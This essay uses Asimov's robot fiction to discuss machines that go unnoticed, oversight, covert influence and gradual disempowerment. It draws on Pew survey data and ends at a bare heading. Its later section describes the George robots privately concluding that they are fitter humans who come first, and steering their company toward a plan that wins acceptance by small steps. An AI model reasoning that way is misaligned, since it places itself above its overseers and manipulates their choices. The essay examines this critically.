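# Asimov's Robots and AI That Goes Unnoticed: Oversight and Human Agency

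## Asimov's robots and the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) was a Russian-born American biochemist and science fiction writer, best known for stories about robots that follow a fixed set of rules, the Three Laws of Robotics. In a few of these works, he imagined machines that become part of ordinary life without people remarking on them. Readers now use those works to think about artificial intelligence (AI) in news feeds, shop prices, hiring, search engines and writing tools. A March 2026 essay in Deseret News, for instance, compares a 1950 story about computers that run the world economy to software that screens job applicants and raises rents. The label "invisible robots" for such machines comes from readers, not Asimov.

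### The writer and the stories

Asimov came to the United States with his family in 1923 and discovered science fiction in the magazines his father sold in a candy store. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac*, he published his first science fiction story in March 1939, earned a chemistry degree at Columbia University that year and a doctorate in 1948, and then taught biochemistry at Boston University until 1958, when he left to write full time. He eventually published more than 400 works, a large share of them popular science and anthologies.

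Asimov wrote his first robot story, "Robbie", in 1939. John W. Campbell, who edited the leading magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, turned it down. *Super Science Stories* printed it in September 1940 as "Strange Playfellow", a title he disliked. Robbie is a mute household robot who looks after a small girl, Gloria Weston. Her mother worries that Gloria is not learning to play with other children and that the robot might malfunction and hurt her, so she nags her husband into sending Robbie back to the factory. Gloria misses Robbie badly, and her father arranges a factory tour so that she will come across him at work. When she sees him, she runs into the path of a moving vehicle. Robbie pulls her out of the way, and Mrs. Weston agrees to let him stay.

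*I, Robot* (1950) collects nine of the stories, which an elderly scientist named Susan Calvin retells to a reporter. Asimov revised "Robbie" for the book to mention the First Law, which did not exist when he wrote the story. He also changed the name of the robot's manufacturer and gave Calvin a brief appearance as a student. Readers of the book therefore see a tidier system than magazine readers did in the 1940s, when Asimov was still working it out.

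Two detective novels followed, *The Caves of Steel* (1954) and *The Naked Sun* (1957). After 1958 Asimov wrote little fiction for two decades, though he still wrote some robot stories. In the 1980s he returned to fiction with long novels, including *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) and *Robots and Empire* (1985), which connect the robots to his other major series, the *Foundation* books about the fall of a galactic empire.

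### The Laws, the brain and the company

In substance, the Three Laws run as follows:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or stand by and let a person come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" (1941) and all three appeared together in "Runaround" (1942), according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. Asimov credited Campbell with formulating them in a conversation in December 1940, but Campbell said they were already implicit in Asimov's stories. Asimov traced the First Law's clause about inaction to a satirical couplet by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough, about people who would never kill but feel no great duty to keep anyone else alive. Much later, in *Robots and Empire*, he placed a Zeroth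 Law about humanity as a whole above the other three.

In Asimov's stories, each robot has a positronic brain, a fictional device made of platinum and iridium, and engineers cannot ordinarily build one without the Laws in it. Asimov took the name from the positron, the electron's antimatter counterpart, which was a recent discovery when he began. The physics is not real, because positrons react catastrophically with ordinary matter, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Positronic Robots* points out. Asimov stayed vague about the hardware because he was interested in the rules.

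The robots are made by U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, a near-monopoly. It only leases them, so that it can recall old models after 25 years at most. Its chief "robopsychologist", Susan Calvin, has the job of working out why a robot is behaving oddly. She does this by reasoning from the Laws to the behavior.

### How a robot gets stuck

"Runaround" is the clearest short example of how Asimov used the Laws. Two troubleshooters, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury to restart an abandoned mining station. They need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps them alive, so Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. When Speedy does not return, the men find him running in a huge circle around the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if drunk.

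Powell eventually works out the reason. Something near the pool could destroy a robot. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy toward the selenium only weakly. Speedy was very expensive, so his makers had strengthened the Third Law, which pushes him away from danger. Far from the pool, the Second Law is stronger, so he advances. As he gets nearer, the danger grows and the Third Law pushes harder, until the two balance. Moving either way from that distance makes him turn back, so he runs along the ring of points where the two are equal.

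The information technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, likens Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. A strict ranking of the Laws would prevent such a stalemate. Obedience outranks self-preservation, so Speedy would walk into the danger and bring back the selenium, or be destroyed trying. He circles only because the Laws work in the positronic brain as forces that vary in strength, and he does so without malfunctioning. An engineer strengthened the law of self-preservation to protect an investment, and a man on Mercury gave an order without much emphasis, neither with the other's choice in mind.

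Speedy is too jammed to take in a new order. The men try to drive him off the ring by putting a chemical that could destroy him in his path, but this only shifts the point of balance, and he settles into a different route. Finally, Powell walks out into heat that will soon kill him. The danger to his life triggers the First Law, which overrides the other two, and Speedy rescues him.

Clarke sorts the many weaknesses that Asimov explored in other stories. Even a single Law can leave a robot unable to act if two people are in equal danger and it can reach only one. Robots can also misinterpret instructions. One that is told to pull a bar "firmly" uses a robot's idea of firmness, bends the bar and wrecks an experiment. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. Clarke adds a case that Asimov does not seem to have examined, in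 which an intruder orders a robot guard to wait in silence until it hears its name. The guard might then no longer protect anyone.

Clarke calls the Three Laws primarily a literary device, and it is a mistake to cite them as Asimov's recipe for safe machines, though people often do. Asimov wrote of his "great relief" that the 61 words of the Laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying plots. He did believe that engineers can and should design machines to be safe, but in his stories he usually took a rule that sounds complete and found a situation in which it goes wrong.

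### The Frankenstein complex

Asimov wrote against what he called the Frankenstein complex, the fear that created beings will turn on their makers. He considered this fear irrational, and Aberystwyth University quotes a definition of it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". He extended the concept to computers. He responded as an engineer would, by treating robots as artifacts that can be designed for safety. People who make things think about how those things might hurt someone, so knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, and pressure cookers have safety valves. The Three Laws serve the same purpose in robots.

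The label is a little unfair to Mary Shelley. In her 1818 novel, the creature is not evil by nature. It turns on Victor Frankenstein after he abandons it, and the idea that it was born a monster comes mostly from the films. A reader could take the book as an argument for Asimov's own position that makers must think ahead about what they make.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* finds little evidence of a fear of robots in the robot stories published around 1940, although Asimov recalled being tired of an endlessly repeated plot in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator". Earlier fiction did include menacing machines, such as the robot that takes over the world in "Rex" (1934) and the rebels of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". By the late 1930s, however, the magazines had turned sentimental. Asimov took the idea for "Robbie" from a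 1939 story about a noble, misunderstood robot, and Campbell rejected "Robbie" because it was too much like another story about a lovable robot. Asimov joined this trend and added the Laws to it.

Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a story in which the frightened person is the robot expert, Calvin, and her fear proves justified. Technicians at a space station work in radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but destroys positronic brains, and their robots keep burning out by rushing in to save them. Officials therefore secretly obtain a few robots with only half of the First Law, which forbids them to injure a person but does not require them to prevent an injury. Calvin is appalled. She reasons that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it. A colleague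 tells her that she is showing a Frankenstein complex, though he admits that it has some justification. By the end, the robot she is hunting has tried to attack her.

### Why there are so few robots on Earth

The public in these stories never fully trusts robots. In "Robbie" the neighbors think the robot is dangerous, and New York has just barred robots from its streets at night. The restrictions spread in *I, Robot*, where Calvin recalls that between 2003 and 2007 most governments banned robots on Earth for every purpose except scientific research. This is partly why U.S. Robots sends its products away from Earth's voters, and why so many of the stories take place on Mercury, on space stations or among the asteroids.

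The company also tries to win people over, sometimes in ways that make its robots less useful. On Mercury, Powell and Donovan find some older robots, built when robots faced a ban on Earth. Their makers gave them servile manners and made them unable to walk without a human riding on their shoulders. These features were meant to advertise the robots' safety, but they did not win the public over. At other times, as in "Little Lost Robot", the company and its customers hide what they are doing from the public.

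Calvin dismisses as ridiculous both the labor unions that did not want robots competing for jobs and the religious groups with what she regards as superstitions. But their complaints differ from a fear of monsters. A worker who expects to lose a job to a robot may be right, and improving the First Law would not help unless robots counted unemployment as harm. Calvin, and often Asimov too, treats resistance as a single irrational complex, which makes it look like an obstacle for clever people to get around, when it might equally be an objection they ought to answer.

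The *Deseret News* essay suggests that Asimov misjudged the public, and that real smart devices and algorithms have met surprisingly little skepticism, perhaps because users feel in control of them. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it points to a limit of the fictional bans, since a city can keep robots off its streets only if people can recognize them. If a machine does not look like a robot, or sits where nobody looks, people will not object to it and no rule obviously applies. Asimov's unnoticed robots avoid public resistance in this way.

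Those robots are exceptions. Anyone would notice Robbie or Speedy, and *The Robot Stories by Isaac Asimov* (Blaha, 2019) describes the early robots generally as humanlike constructions of metal, with giant computers and lifelike humanoids arriving later. The idea of machines that people fail to notice comes from a handful of works: "Evidence" (1946), "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), *The Caves of Steel*, *The Naked Sun*, "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) and some of the novels of the 1980s.

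Powell and Donovan could see Speedy going round in circles, knew which rules he was following, and had a way to break the loop. People dealing with a machine they have not noticed may lack all these advantages, which raises three questions about any such machine, in Asimov's fiction or in present use. Can people tell that it is there and what it is doing to them? Can they contest its decisions and have them changed? Can anybody control it, by correcting it or switching it off?

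## Four ways a machine can go unnoticed

People overlook machines for different reasons. A caller may mistake a synthetic voice for a person's. A shopper may not know that software set the price on the screen. Someone who has had a thermostat for ten years may have stopped thinking about it. And a person who knows all about a machine can still miss how it affects their choices. Telling people about the machine solves the problem in some of these cases and does nothing in others, so calling them all "invisibility" would be misleading.

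| Term | What people miss | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised machine | That the "person" they are dealing with is a machine | Would you be surprised to learn that it is a machine? |
| Embedded machine | That a product or service has a machine inside it | Would you be surprised to learn that it is there? |
| Familiar machine | Its presence from day to day, though they could point it out if asked | Would you be surprised to learn that it is still running? |
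| Covert influence | Its effect on their choices or circumstances | Would you be surprised to learn that it changed your choice? |

The terms describe a machine's relation to particular people, so the same machine can fit different terms for different people. Software that ranks job applications is an embedded machine to an applicant who imagines a recruiter reading every letter, but a familiar one to the recruiter who opens it each morning.

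Covert influence is an effect, so any kind of machine can have it, including one that everybody is watching. In "The Evitable Conflict", everyone knows about the Machines, but the Machines still covertly steer the world.

A single sentence of disclosure can end a disguise. It can also reveal an embedded machine, though people may get used to it and forget it again. Telling people about a familiar machine achieves little, because they already know. Covert influence can continue even after a full explanation. A shopper may learn that a store lists its most profitable goods first and still not know what they would have bought from a different list. Finding out requires a comparison, usually between two groups of people who saw different lists, and no single shopper can make it.

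These senses are easy to confuse. ACM Ubiquity's *The Robot*, an essay about remarkable everyday objects, lists robots that people know "without really being aware of it", including a car's cruise control and daemons, the background programs that provide services inside an operating system. But cruise control is a familiar machine, because a driver switches it on, feels the car hold its speed and could point to the button. Most computer owners have never heard of a daemon, which makes it an embedded machine for them.

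### Opacity and secrecy

A loan applicant who knows that a bank's model turned them down has noticed the machine, even if neither they nor the loan officer can find out why it did so. This problem is opacity, and the applicant needs an explanation or an outside inspection. A machine can also go unnoticed when its rule is simple. For example, an online shop might charge customers with expensive phones 10% more without their knowing.

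Secrecy requires someone to withhold a fact on purpose. In "Little Lost Robot", the people on the space station could see the modified robots, but officials hid from the public that the robots lacked half of the First Law. An embedded machine can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it. The company may have described it in a press release and in the terms of service, which hardly anyone read. A leak or a court order can end a secret, but it would reveal nothing new about a machine the company has already disclosed.

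### The household robots of *The Naked Sun*

In *The Naked Sun* (1957), Asimov built a murder mystery around a familiar machine. The detective, Elijah Baley, travels from Earth to Solaria, a planet where 20,000 people share 30 million square miles with about 200 million robots, according to SuperSummary's study guide *The Naked Sun*. That is 10,000 robots per person. The robots do all the labor. Solarians live far apart on vast estates and talk by hologram, which they call "viewing". They find it repellent to be in the same room, which they call "seeing", and even married couples are content to view each other most of the time, as Tearle explains in *The Machine Restarts* (2021).

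The victim, Rikaine Delmarre, oversaw the growing of fetuses outside the womb. His wife, Gladia, heard him shout, ran to his laboratory and found him with his skull crushed. She passed out, and robots found her. Since Solarians let nobody but a spouse come near them, everyone agrees that only she could have killed him. But the investigators have found no weapon, and she had no time to get rid of one. The only witness is a robot whose positronic brain has broken down.

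The weapon was the robot's arm. Delmarre had been testing an experimental model with detachable limbs, and one of them was used as a club and then reattached. Everyone knew the robot was there. According to TV Tropes' *The Naked Sun*, a page on a fan-written wiki, they assumed it had played no part in the murder, so nobody thought to inspect its body.

The First Law stops a robot from knowingly killing anyone, so the Solarians reasonably rule out robots as suspects. Their mistake is to overlook robots as objects at the scene too, though someone would have examined a poker lying by the body. Even the robot's ruined brain seems to need no special explanation, because a robot can break down after merely failing to prevent a death. Baley gets a hint from a different robot, which unknowingly serves poisoned water and is left with only a lisp. The robot in the laboratory was completely incoherent,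 which suggests that it had done more than watch.

Other robots destroyed much of the evidence before Baley arrived, though nobody had ordered a cover-up. They were doing their chores, which included cleaning the scene and preparing the body for cremation. TV Tropes notes that the same thing keeps happening after later attacks, and that Baley saves evidence only from the attempt on his own life.

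The culprit, Jothan Leebig, is Solaria's leading roboticist. *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov* (Milicia, 2019) describes him as tricking robots into becoming "agents of crime". The First Law covers only harm that a robot knows about, and Leebig exploits this. One robot might stir a powder into a drink without knowing it is poison, and another might serve the drink without knowing about the powder. Neither would break the Law. In Delmarre's case, Leebig arranged for the robot to hand its arm to Gladia during one of the couple's violent quarrels. She struck the blow in a blackout and remembers nothing, and Baley keeps her part in it secret. Gladia was under covert influence because she knew the robot was in the house but not that Leebig had set up that moment.

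The novel also has a disguised machine, Baley's partner R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot who looks human. The Solarians take him for a man, although they live among robots all their lives. When Daneel comes to arrest Leebig, a roboticist, Leebig swallows poison because he thinks Daneel is human and cannot bear to share a room with another person.

Mystery writers had already used the same device with human workers. In G. K. Chesterton's "The Invisible Man" (1911), four honest watchers swear that nobody has entered a building. The murderer is the postman, whom they saw but did not count as anybody. A detective who thinks of the postman can question him and look for a motive, but the robot on Solaria has no motive, does not understand what it is taking part in and can no longer give a coherent account of it. Baley has to find the person responsible by working out who gave the robots their instructions,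 and why.

### Technology designed to disappear

Asimov treats the Solarians' inattention as a weakness, but many engineers have aimed for something like it. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California, wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (*Scientific American*, 1991) that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." He called his program "ubiquitous computing". He and his colleagues were building computers in sizes from badges and notepads to wall displays, and he expected a room to hold hundreds of them.

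Weiser's model was writing, perhaps the first information technology, which now appears on street signs, billboards and even candy wrappers. People who can read take in a sign at a glance without setting out to read it. He attributed this kind of disappearance more to human psychology than to the technology, since people stop being aware of anything they have learned well enough, which frees them to think about what they are trying to do. Personal computers in 1991, by contrast, required users to focus on the machine itself.

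So Weiser did not mean concealment, since a street sign works only if people can see it, and anyone can stop and examine one. He also used the example of the electric motor. Early factories ran many machines from a single engine, whereas a typical car in 1991 had more than 20 small motors for jobs such as starting the engine, working the wipers and locking the doors. Weiser wrote that a driver who paid close attention might notice each one starting, though there would be no point. In this report's terms, writing is a familiar technology and most of those motors are embedded machines. Using "disappear" for both obscures a difference that matters more for computers than for motors, because a computer, unlike a wiper motor, can collect information about the driver.

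Weiser warned that hundreds of linked computers in every room, all able to sense the people nearby, could make earlier totalitarianism look like anarchy. He hoped that good design and encryption would protect privacy. He paid less attention to a conflict of interest that now seems obvious, in which the company that supplies the background computer earns money by steering its user. His ideal works best when the user has chosen the goal and the machine only helps with it.

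In 2015 the magazine *Foreign Affairs* extended the idea to robots. *In the future, robots will be ubiquitous* (Tobe, 2015) quotes the passage, which repeats Weiser's opening lines, notes that computers have already become that widespread, and predicts that "in the future, robots will, too". A robot that moves around a house can hardly be an embedded machine, because it gets in people's way, but it can become a familiar one, as on Solaria.

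Makers of AI products now advertise the same quality, often calling it "ambient". In March 2025 Microsoft announced Dragon Copilot, an assistant for doctors, and promoted its ambient listening. The software picks up the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, so the doctor can spend less time typing. In August 2025 Google introduced Magic Cue on its Pixel 10 phones. It uses sources such as the owner's email and calendar to offer information, like flight details during a call to an airline, before the owner asks.

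Both products fit Weiser's aim of freeing attention for the task. Dragon Copilot is likely to become a familiar machine to the doctor, but the same software in the same room would be an embedded one to a patient whom nobody has told about the recording. With Magic Cue, the owner sees each suggestion and can ignore it, but it is harder to notice what the software did not suggest.

### The AI effect

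People can also notice a machine without thinking of it as AI. The essay *The Robot* defines a robot as any mechanical device that carries on with a task after a person has started it. Even an hourglass fits this definition, though people who see one would not call it a robot.

Computer scientists have long complained of a similar pattern, the AI effect, in which people stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said that he had instead defined intelligence as whatever machines hadn't done yet. Route-finding is a good example of the effect. In the late 1960s, researchers in California developed a search method called A* while working on Shakey, one of the first mobile robots that could plan its own actions. Route planners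 and video games have used A* and related methods ever since, but a driver looking for a way around a traffic jam is unlikely to think of these methods as robotics.

It makes sense to save "AI" for abilities that still seem remarkable, because a word that covered every program that can sort mail or find a road would be of little use. Since chatbots became popular, companies have also done the opposite, putting the label on products they would once have called "software". But the label matters when people describe what they use or what they object to. In surveys, many people who use products that contain AI say they do not use it. Somebody who opposes "AI in hiring" may not object to a "screening tool" that does the same job.

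### What people notice when systems fail

In *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star argued that people normally rely on infrastructure without thinking about it and notice it when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. She also argued that whether something is in the background depends on the person. A flight of stairs is background for most people who enter a building but a barrier for someone in a wheelchair. On Solaria, robots were background to everybody except the roboticist, who studied them and so could see how to use them for murder.

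In November 2026 a run of failures gave many people this experience at once. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes them. On November 11 a Microsoft outage interrupted email and other workplace tools around the world, along with the company's AI assistant, Copilot. On November 13 a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase on November 16, and the next day Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble.

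Jake Smith, a content creator, told the reporters that the cluster of outages had made people realize "how many parts of their lives they've handed over" to systems that nobody fully understands. Star might have predicted that reaction. But the outages did not show people what had gone wrong. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. The defect had been in place for months by November, when people whose inboxes stopped working saw only the resulting failure. Without an explanation, people on social media traded jokes and conspiracy theories.

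The evidence does not support reading the episode as a case of AI running out of control. The government and the affected companies said nothing linked the disruptions to one another or to a cyberattack. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but that was a separate incident. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or AI agents. The other companies gave the reporters no further details, and the report does not identify AI as the direct cause of any of the failures.

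Grantham-Philips and colleagues did find an indirect connection to AI. AI had recently helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organizations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up properly after being patched. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. In the first version of the story, Grantham-Philips and colleagues quoted Senator Mark Warner, who saw "good reason to believe" that the disruptions were side effects of work to make systems safer. If Clayton was right, AI played a part in the NSA outage that nobody could have guessed from the outage itself.

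Breakdowns also don't alert people to many of the machines that matter most, because they only expose systems that stop. Covert influence may be strongest when everything is working normally. For example, a hiring program that wrongly rejects good candidates keeps running, and it seems to work well because the employer gets the shortlist on time and can't compare it with the rejected candidates.

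### Four hard cases

Most people with an email account know that a spam filter sorts their mail, but they forget about it until an expected message fails to arrive. This is normally harmless, because the email provider and the user both want to keep out junk, and the user can recover a message from the spam folder. But mail that the provider's servers refuse outright never reaches any folder, so a person could miss a job offer and never find out.

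A weather app probably involves an embedded machine. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model in its regular service, alongside its physics-based model. Few people who check a weather app could say which kind of model produced the forecast, and they might be surprised to learn that AI was involved. Most would have no reason to mind, because the forecasters gain nothing by getting it wrong and anyone can check the forecast against that day's weather.

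A search summary labeled "AI" is neither disguised nor embedded, at least for a reader who sees the label. After a few months of daily use, that reader may hardly notice it. Even a reader who looks at the label every time cannot tell from it which pages the software left out, so the summary's influence can be covert even though the label is truthful. For example, someone who asks which kind of mortgage to choose and reads only the summary cannot tell whether another selection of sources would have led them to a different choice.

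The human clerk who reads out a computer's decision is the hardest case to classify. The clerk is a real person, so there is no disguised machine. If the clerk says "we have decided to refuse your claim", the claimant is dealing with an embedded machine and will probably picture an official weighing the file. If the clerk says "the computer has refused your claim and I can't see why", the claimant knows about the machine, and the problem is opacity. This affects how the claimant contests the same decision, because someone who believes that an official weighed the file will try to persuade the official, while someone who knows about the computer may ask what data it used and whether the data were correct.

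### When it matters

Whether it is wrong for a machine to go unnoticed depends less on the stakes than on whether those who run it gain when the people affected lose. A hurricane forecast can be a matter of life and death, but if it is accurate, people are no worse off for not knowing whether AI produced it. An insurer could put the same weather model into a system that sets premiums house by house. The forecasts would be just as good, but homeowners would have a reason to know about the model, because an error in the insurer's favor would cost them money and the insurer would have little incentive to look for it.

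It also matters whether people can refuse the machine. A person who dislikes a phone's suggestions can turn them off, and a customer who distrusts one shop's prices can often try another, but someone claiming a public benefit usually has only one agency to go to. People cannot refuse a machine they do not know about, so when they fail to notice it, they lose a choice they might otherwise have had. But learning about the computer does not leave a claimant better off if there is no way to appeal.

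There is a persuasive case for always telling people when a machine is disguised as a human, whatever the stakes, because people confide in someone they take for human and may feel wronged by the deception even if nothing bad comes of it. For embedded machines, notices are better saved for cases where the stakes are high, interests conflict and people could act on the information. Otherwise every spelling checker and camera autofocus would need a notice, and people would probably learn to ignore them, as they have learned to click away the cookie banners on European websites.

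People who judge machines one at a time can miss how harmless cases add up. No single convenience in November 2026 seemed like much to hand over, and people realized how much they had handed over only when several failed within a week. A company could use this to avoid resistance by introducing machines too trivial for anyone to object to. This is roughly the plan in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", where the company begins with robot birds and insects.

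## Winning acceptance by small steps

In "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), U.S. Robots is going out of business because governments still ban robots on Earth and the public still fears them. According to Writing Atlas' plot summary, *That Thou Art Mindful of Him*, the company has two years before liquidation, even though it once saved humanity from ecological disaster.

### Two robots named George

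Besides public fear, the company faces a problem with the Second Law, which requires a robot to obey human beings without specifying which ones. This hardly matters on a space station, where most people are trained scientists and engineers, but on a city street any passerby could order somebody else's robot to walk into the river. As Clarke points out, the Laws give no class of people, not even a robot's owner, a stronger claim to obedience than any other. He sees in this the egalitarian principle behind most democracies, but it is a defect for a company that hopes to sell robots to the public. The story raises the question of whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot, a criminal, or a decent person who does not know what the order will lead to.

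Keith Harriman, the director of research, designs a series of robots, nicknamed George, that start by obeying everyone and gradually learn to judge who gives orders responsibly. Harriman secretly puts the problem to George Ten, quoting the psalm that gives the story its title: "What is man, that thou art mindful of him?" The Laws refer to human beings, but nobody has told the robots exactly what a human being is. George Ten says he can't get any further without talking to George Nine, the model before him.

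The two robots work out a sales plan together. People must first get used to having robots around, so the company should stop offering them humanlike robots and instead build simple machines, shaped like birds and insects, that do useful ecological work such as controlling pests. A robot bird that hunts one kind of insect takes no orders from strangers and could hardly hurt anyone, so it does not need the Three Laws. The company starts with a bird, and it switches the Georges off and stores them.

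The two Georges are not entirely switched off. Now and then their power rises enough for them to exchange a few words, and over a long time they finish the discussion that Harriman began. They agree that a robot should obey people who are "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" ahead of people who are not, and that skin color, sexuality and disability have no bearing on fitness. They reason that being made of metal has no bearing either, since it is also a matter of outward form. Each George judges the other to be a human being, and a fitter one than the rest. They therefore put themselves first wherever the Laws require a robot to protect and obey humans.

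The robots have not broken any Law. A fair-minded person might accept each step of their reasoning, and the rule against judging by appearance is a good one. Their reasoning goes wrong because Harriman asked them which humans deserve obedience and left them to decide who counts as human.

It is unclear how much the Georges intended from the start. Writing Atlas describes them as tricking people into replacing parts of nature with robots, until humanoid robots can return. But they only work out their claim to be human at the end of the story, so their earlier advice could have been an honest answer to a commercial question. Either way, the company adopted the plan without asking where it would lead, even though the advisers who proposed it stood to gain from it.

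### The plan as an argument

The Georges' plan rests on three premises:

1. People resist machines that look powerful.
2. They do not resist small, useful machines.
3. Comfort with small machines carries over to stronger ones.

The conclusion is that the stronger machines never have to face an open choice.

The first premise, which is partly the Frankenstein complex, has some support outside fiction. Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, cites strong evidence that people tolerate errors far more readily in humans than in machines. Society will therefore accept driverless cars only when their accident rates are many times lower than human drivers'. The second premise is also plausible. Mulgan counts tens of millions of robots that now vacuum floors and mow lawns, and hardly anyone campaigns against them.

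The argument depends most on the third premise. Without it, the company could sell a great many birds and be no closer to selling a George. Robot vacuum cleaners cannot test this premise, because their owners have not yet been offered a stronger household robot. Mulgan attributes the lack of such robots partly to slow progress on dexterity, since robots still cannot competently tie a shoelace. Asimov's own fiction gives some reason to doubt the premise, because the servile robots on Mercury never won the public over, and people did not warm to robots even after U.S. Robots had saved them from ecological disaster.

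Even if all three premises are true, they aren't enough to establish the conclusion. People who felt comfortable with humanoid robots might well vote for them, but that doesn't explain why nobody asked them. The plan avoids asking them by weakening the ban one exception at a time. Lawmakers who allow a robot bird have no strong reason to refuse a robot bee, and after enough exceptions there may be little of the ban left to debate.

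### What Americans think of the AI they use

Chatbots provide a better test than vacuum cleaners, because they became more capable while people were getting used to them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from February 17 to 23. In it, 49% said they use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they use them daily. The comparison is inexact because Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever used* one, and in 2026 it asked whether people *ever use* them. Chatbot use did rise, though. On a separate question about ChatGPT, which kept the same wording, the share who had used it rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025.

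If comfort carried over easily, a public with this much practice should be fairly relaxed about where AI is going. It is not:

- 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Most of the rest expected an equal mix.
- 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.
- Adults under 30 were the most negative, with 48% expecting harm to society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

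The age difference is the hardest finding to reconcile with the Georges' argument. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), but the age group that uses it most is not the most at ease. This is not because people find chatbots useless, since 30% of all adults, including the half who do not use them, said chatbots help their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. Contrary to the third premise, people can evidently like a tool without coming to like the direction of the technology behind it.

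But the survey cannot show how using chatbots affects people's opinions. Since 51% of adults do not use them, the pessimists could be mostly non-users. Young adults as a group use AI more and expect more harm from it, but the heaviest users among them may not be the most pessimistic. Young adults also have other reasons to worry, such as looking for a first job. Chatbot use might even improve people's opinions of AI while bad news worsens everyone's, in which case opinion would be more hostile without chatbots.

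Forces other than habituation can strongly shift public opinion about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% between 2024 and 2026, while the share among Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The White House changed parties in between, which is a much more likely explanation than anything people learned from chatbots. Researchers could test habituation properly by giving a simple assistant to a random half of a group and later asking both halves whether they would accept a more powerful one.

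The survey is also less reassuring because small steps may work without making people comfortable. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries in search results. Many of them probably never decided to start, because the summaries appeared in their usual searches. A company can profit from customers who complain, as long as they keep using the product. The Georges' third premise would then need only a small change, to say that *dependence* on small machines, rather than comfort with them, carries over to stronger ones.

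### Sleepwalking

In *Technologies as Forms of Life*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1983) described a more general form of the worry, which doesn't depend on scheming robots or contented customers. He called it "technological somnambulism" and wrote that people "willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence." He blamed this partly on two beliefs that he rejected. One is that technologies are neutral tools, good or bad only in how people use them. The other, technological determinism, is that technology drives social change and people can do little except watch. Someone who holds either belief has little reason to ask what kind of life a new device will bring.

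*Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a set of university lecture notes on the essay, retells one of Winner's examples. A driver sees a neighbor out walking and wants to invite him to dinner. He honks, which annoys the neighbor, then slows down and shouts. The neighbor cannot hear him clearly or tell who is shouting, and the driver behind starts honking too. The two could have chatted on the sidewalk, but one of them is in a car. Neither of them chose this when cars arrived, and buyers of early cars did not choose sprawling cities where it is hard to walk anywhere. According to the notes, adopting a technology is like signing a social contract and learning the terms afterward. When people adopt it, they consider whether it is convenient, efficient or profitable.

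A technology gets harder to refuse as it becomes established. The Kirkus review of Winner's 1986 book *The Whale and the Reactor* quotes its claim that devices "shed their tool-like qualities" once they are part of everyday life. Loeb's review of the second edition, *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, argues that noticing what has happened may not help, because by then the systems have so much momentum that turning them off seems impossible. Winner wrote that dependence on highly centralized organizations had grown "without anyone having explicitly chosen it". Gradual disempowerment is the worry that the same thing could happen with AI across a whole society.

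But often somebody has made a choice. In one of Winner's own examples, the owners of a nineteenth-century reaper factory brought in machinery to break the union, and it made the reapers neither better nor cheaper. In such cases, sleepwalking describes the public better than the owners. U.S. Robots likewise sells its robot birds to win acceptance for robots, while its customers see only a useful bird.

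Recent evidence suggests that people take up AI without much deliberation. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that most uptake is part of a routine, and cites an analysis of peer reviews submitted to AI conferences. The analysts estimated that reviews contained more text modified by language models when they came in close to the deadline or when the reviewers reported less confidence. A tired reviewer with an hour left is deciding how to get through that evening, not how scientists should judge one another's work.

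Still, 63% of the public say that AI is moving too fast, and Winner's word "sleeprunning" describes them better than "sleepwalking". He suggested it to Brien in 2000, in *On Technologies as Forms of Life and Other Matters*, because people were letting technology lead while they scrambled to catch up. Pew's respondents seem awake and uneasy, but they have few ways to act on their unease apart from giving up something useful, and one person who gives up a chatbot will not slow AI down.

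### Learning by use

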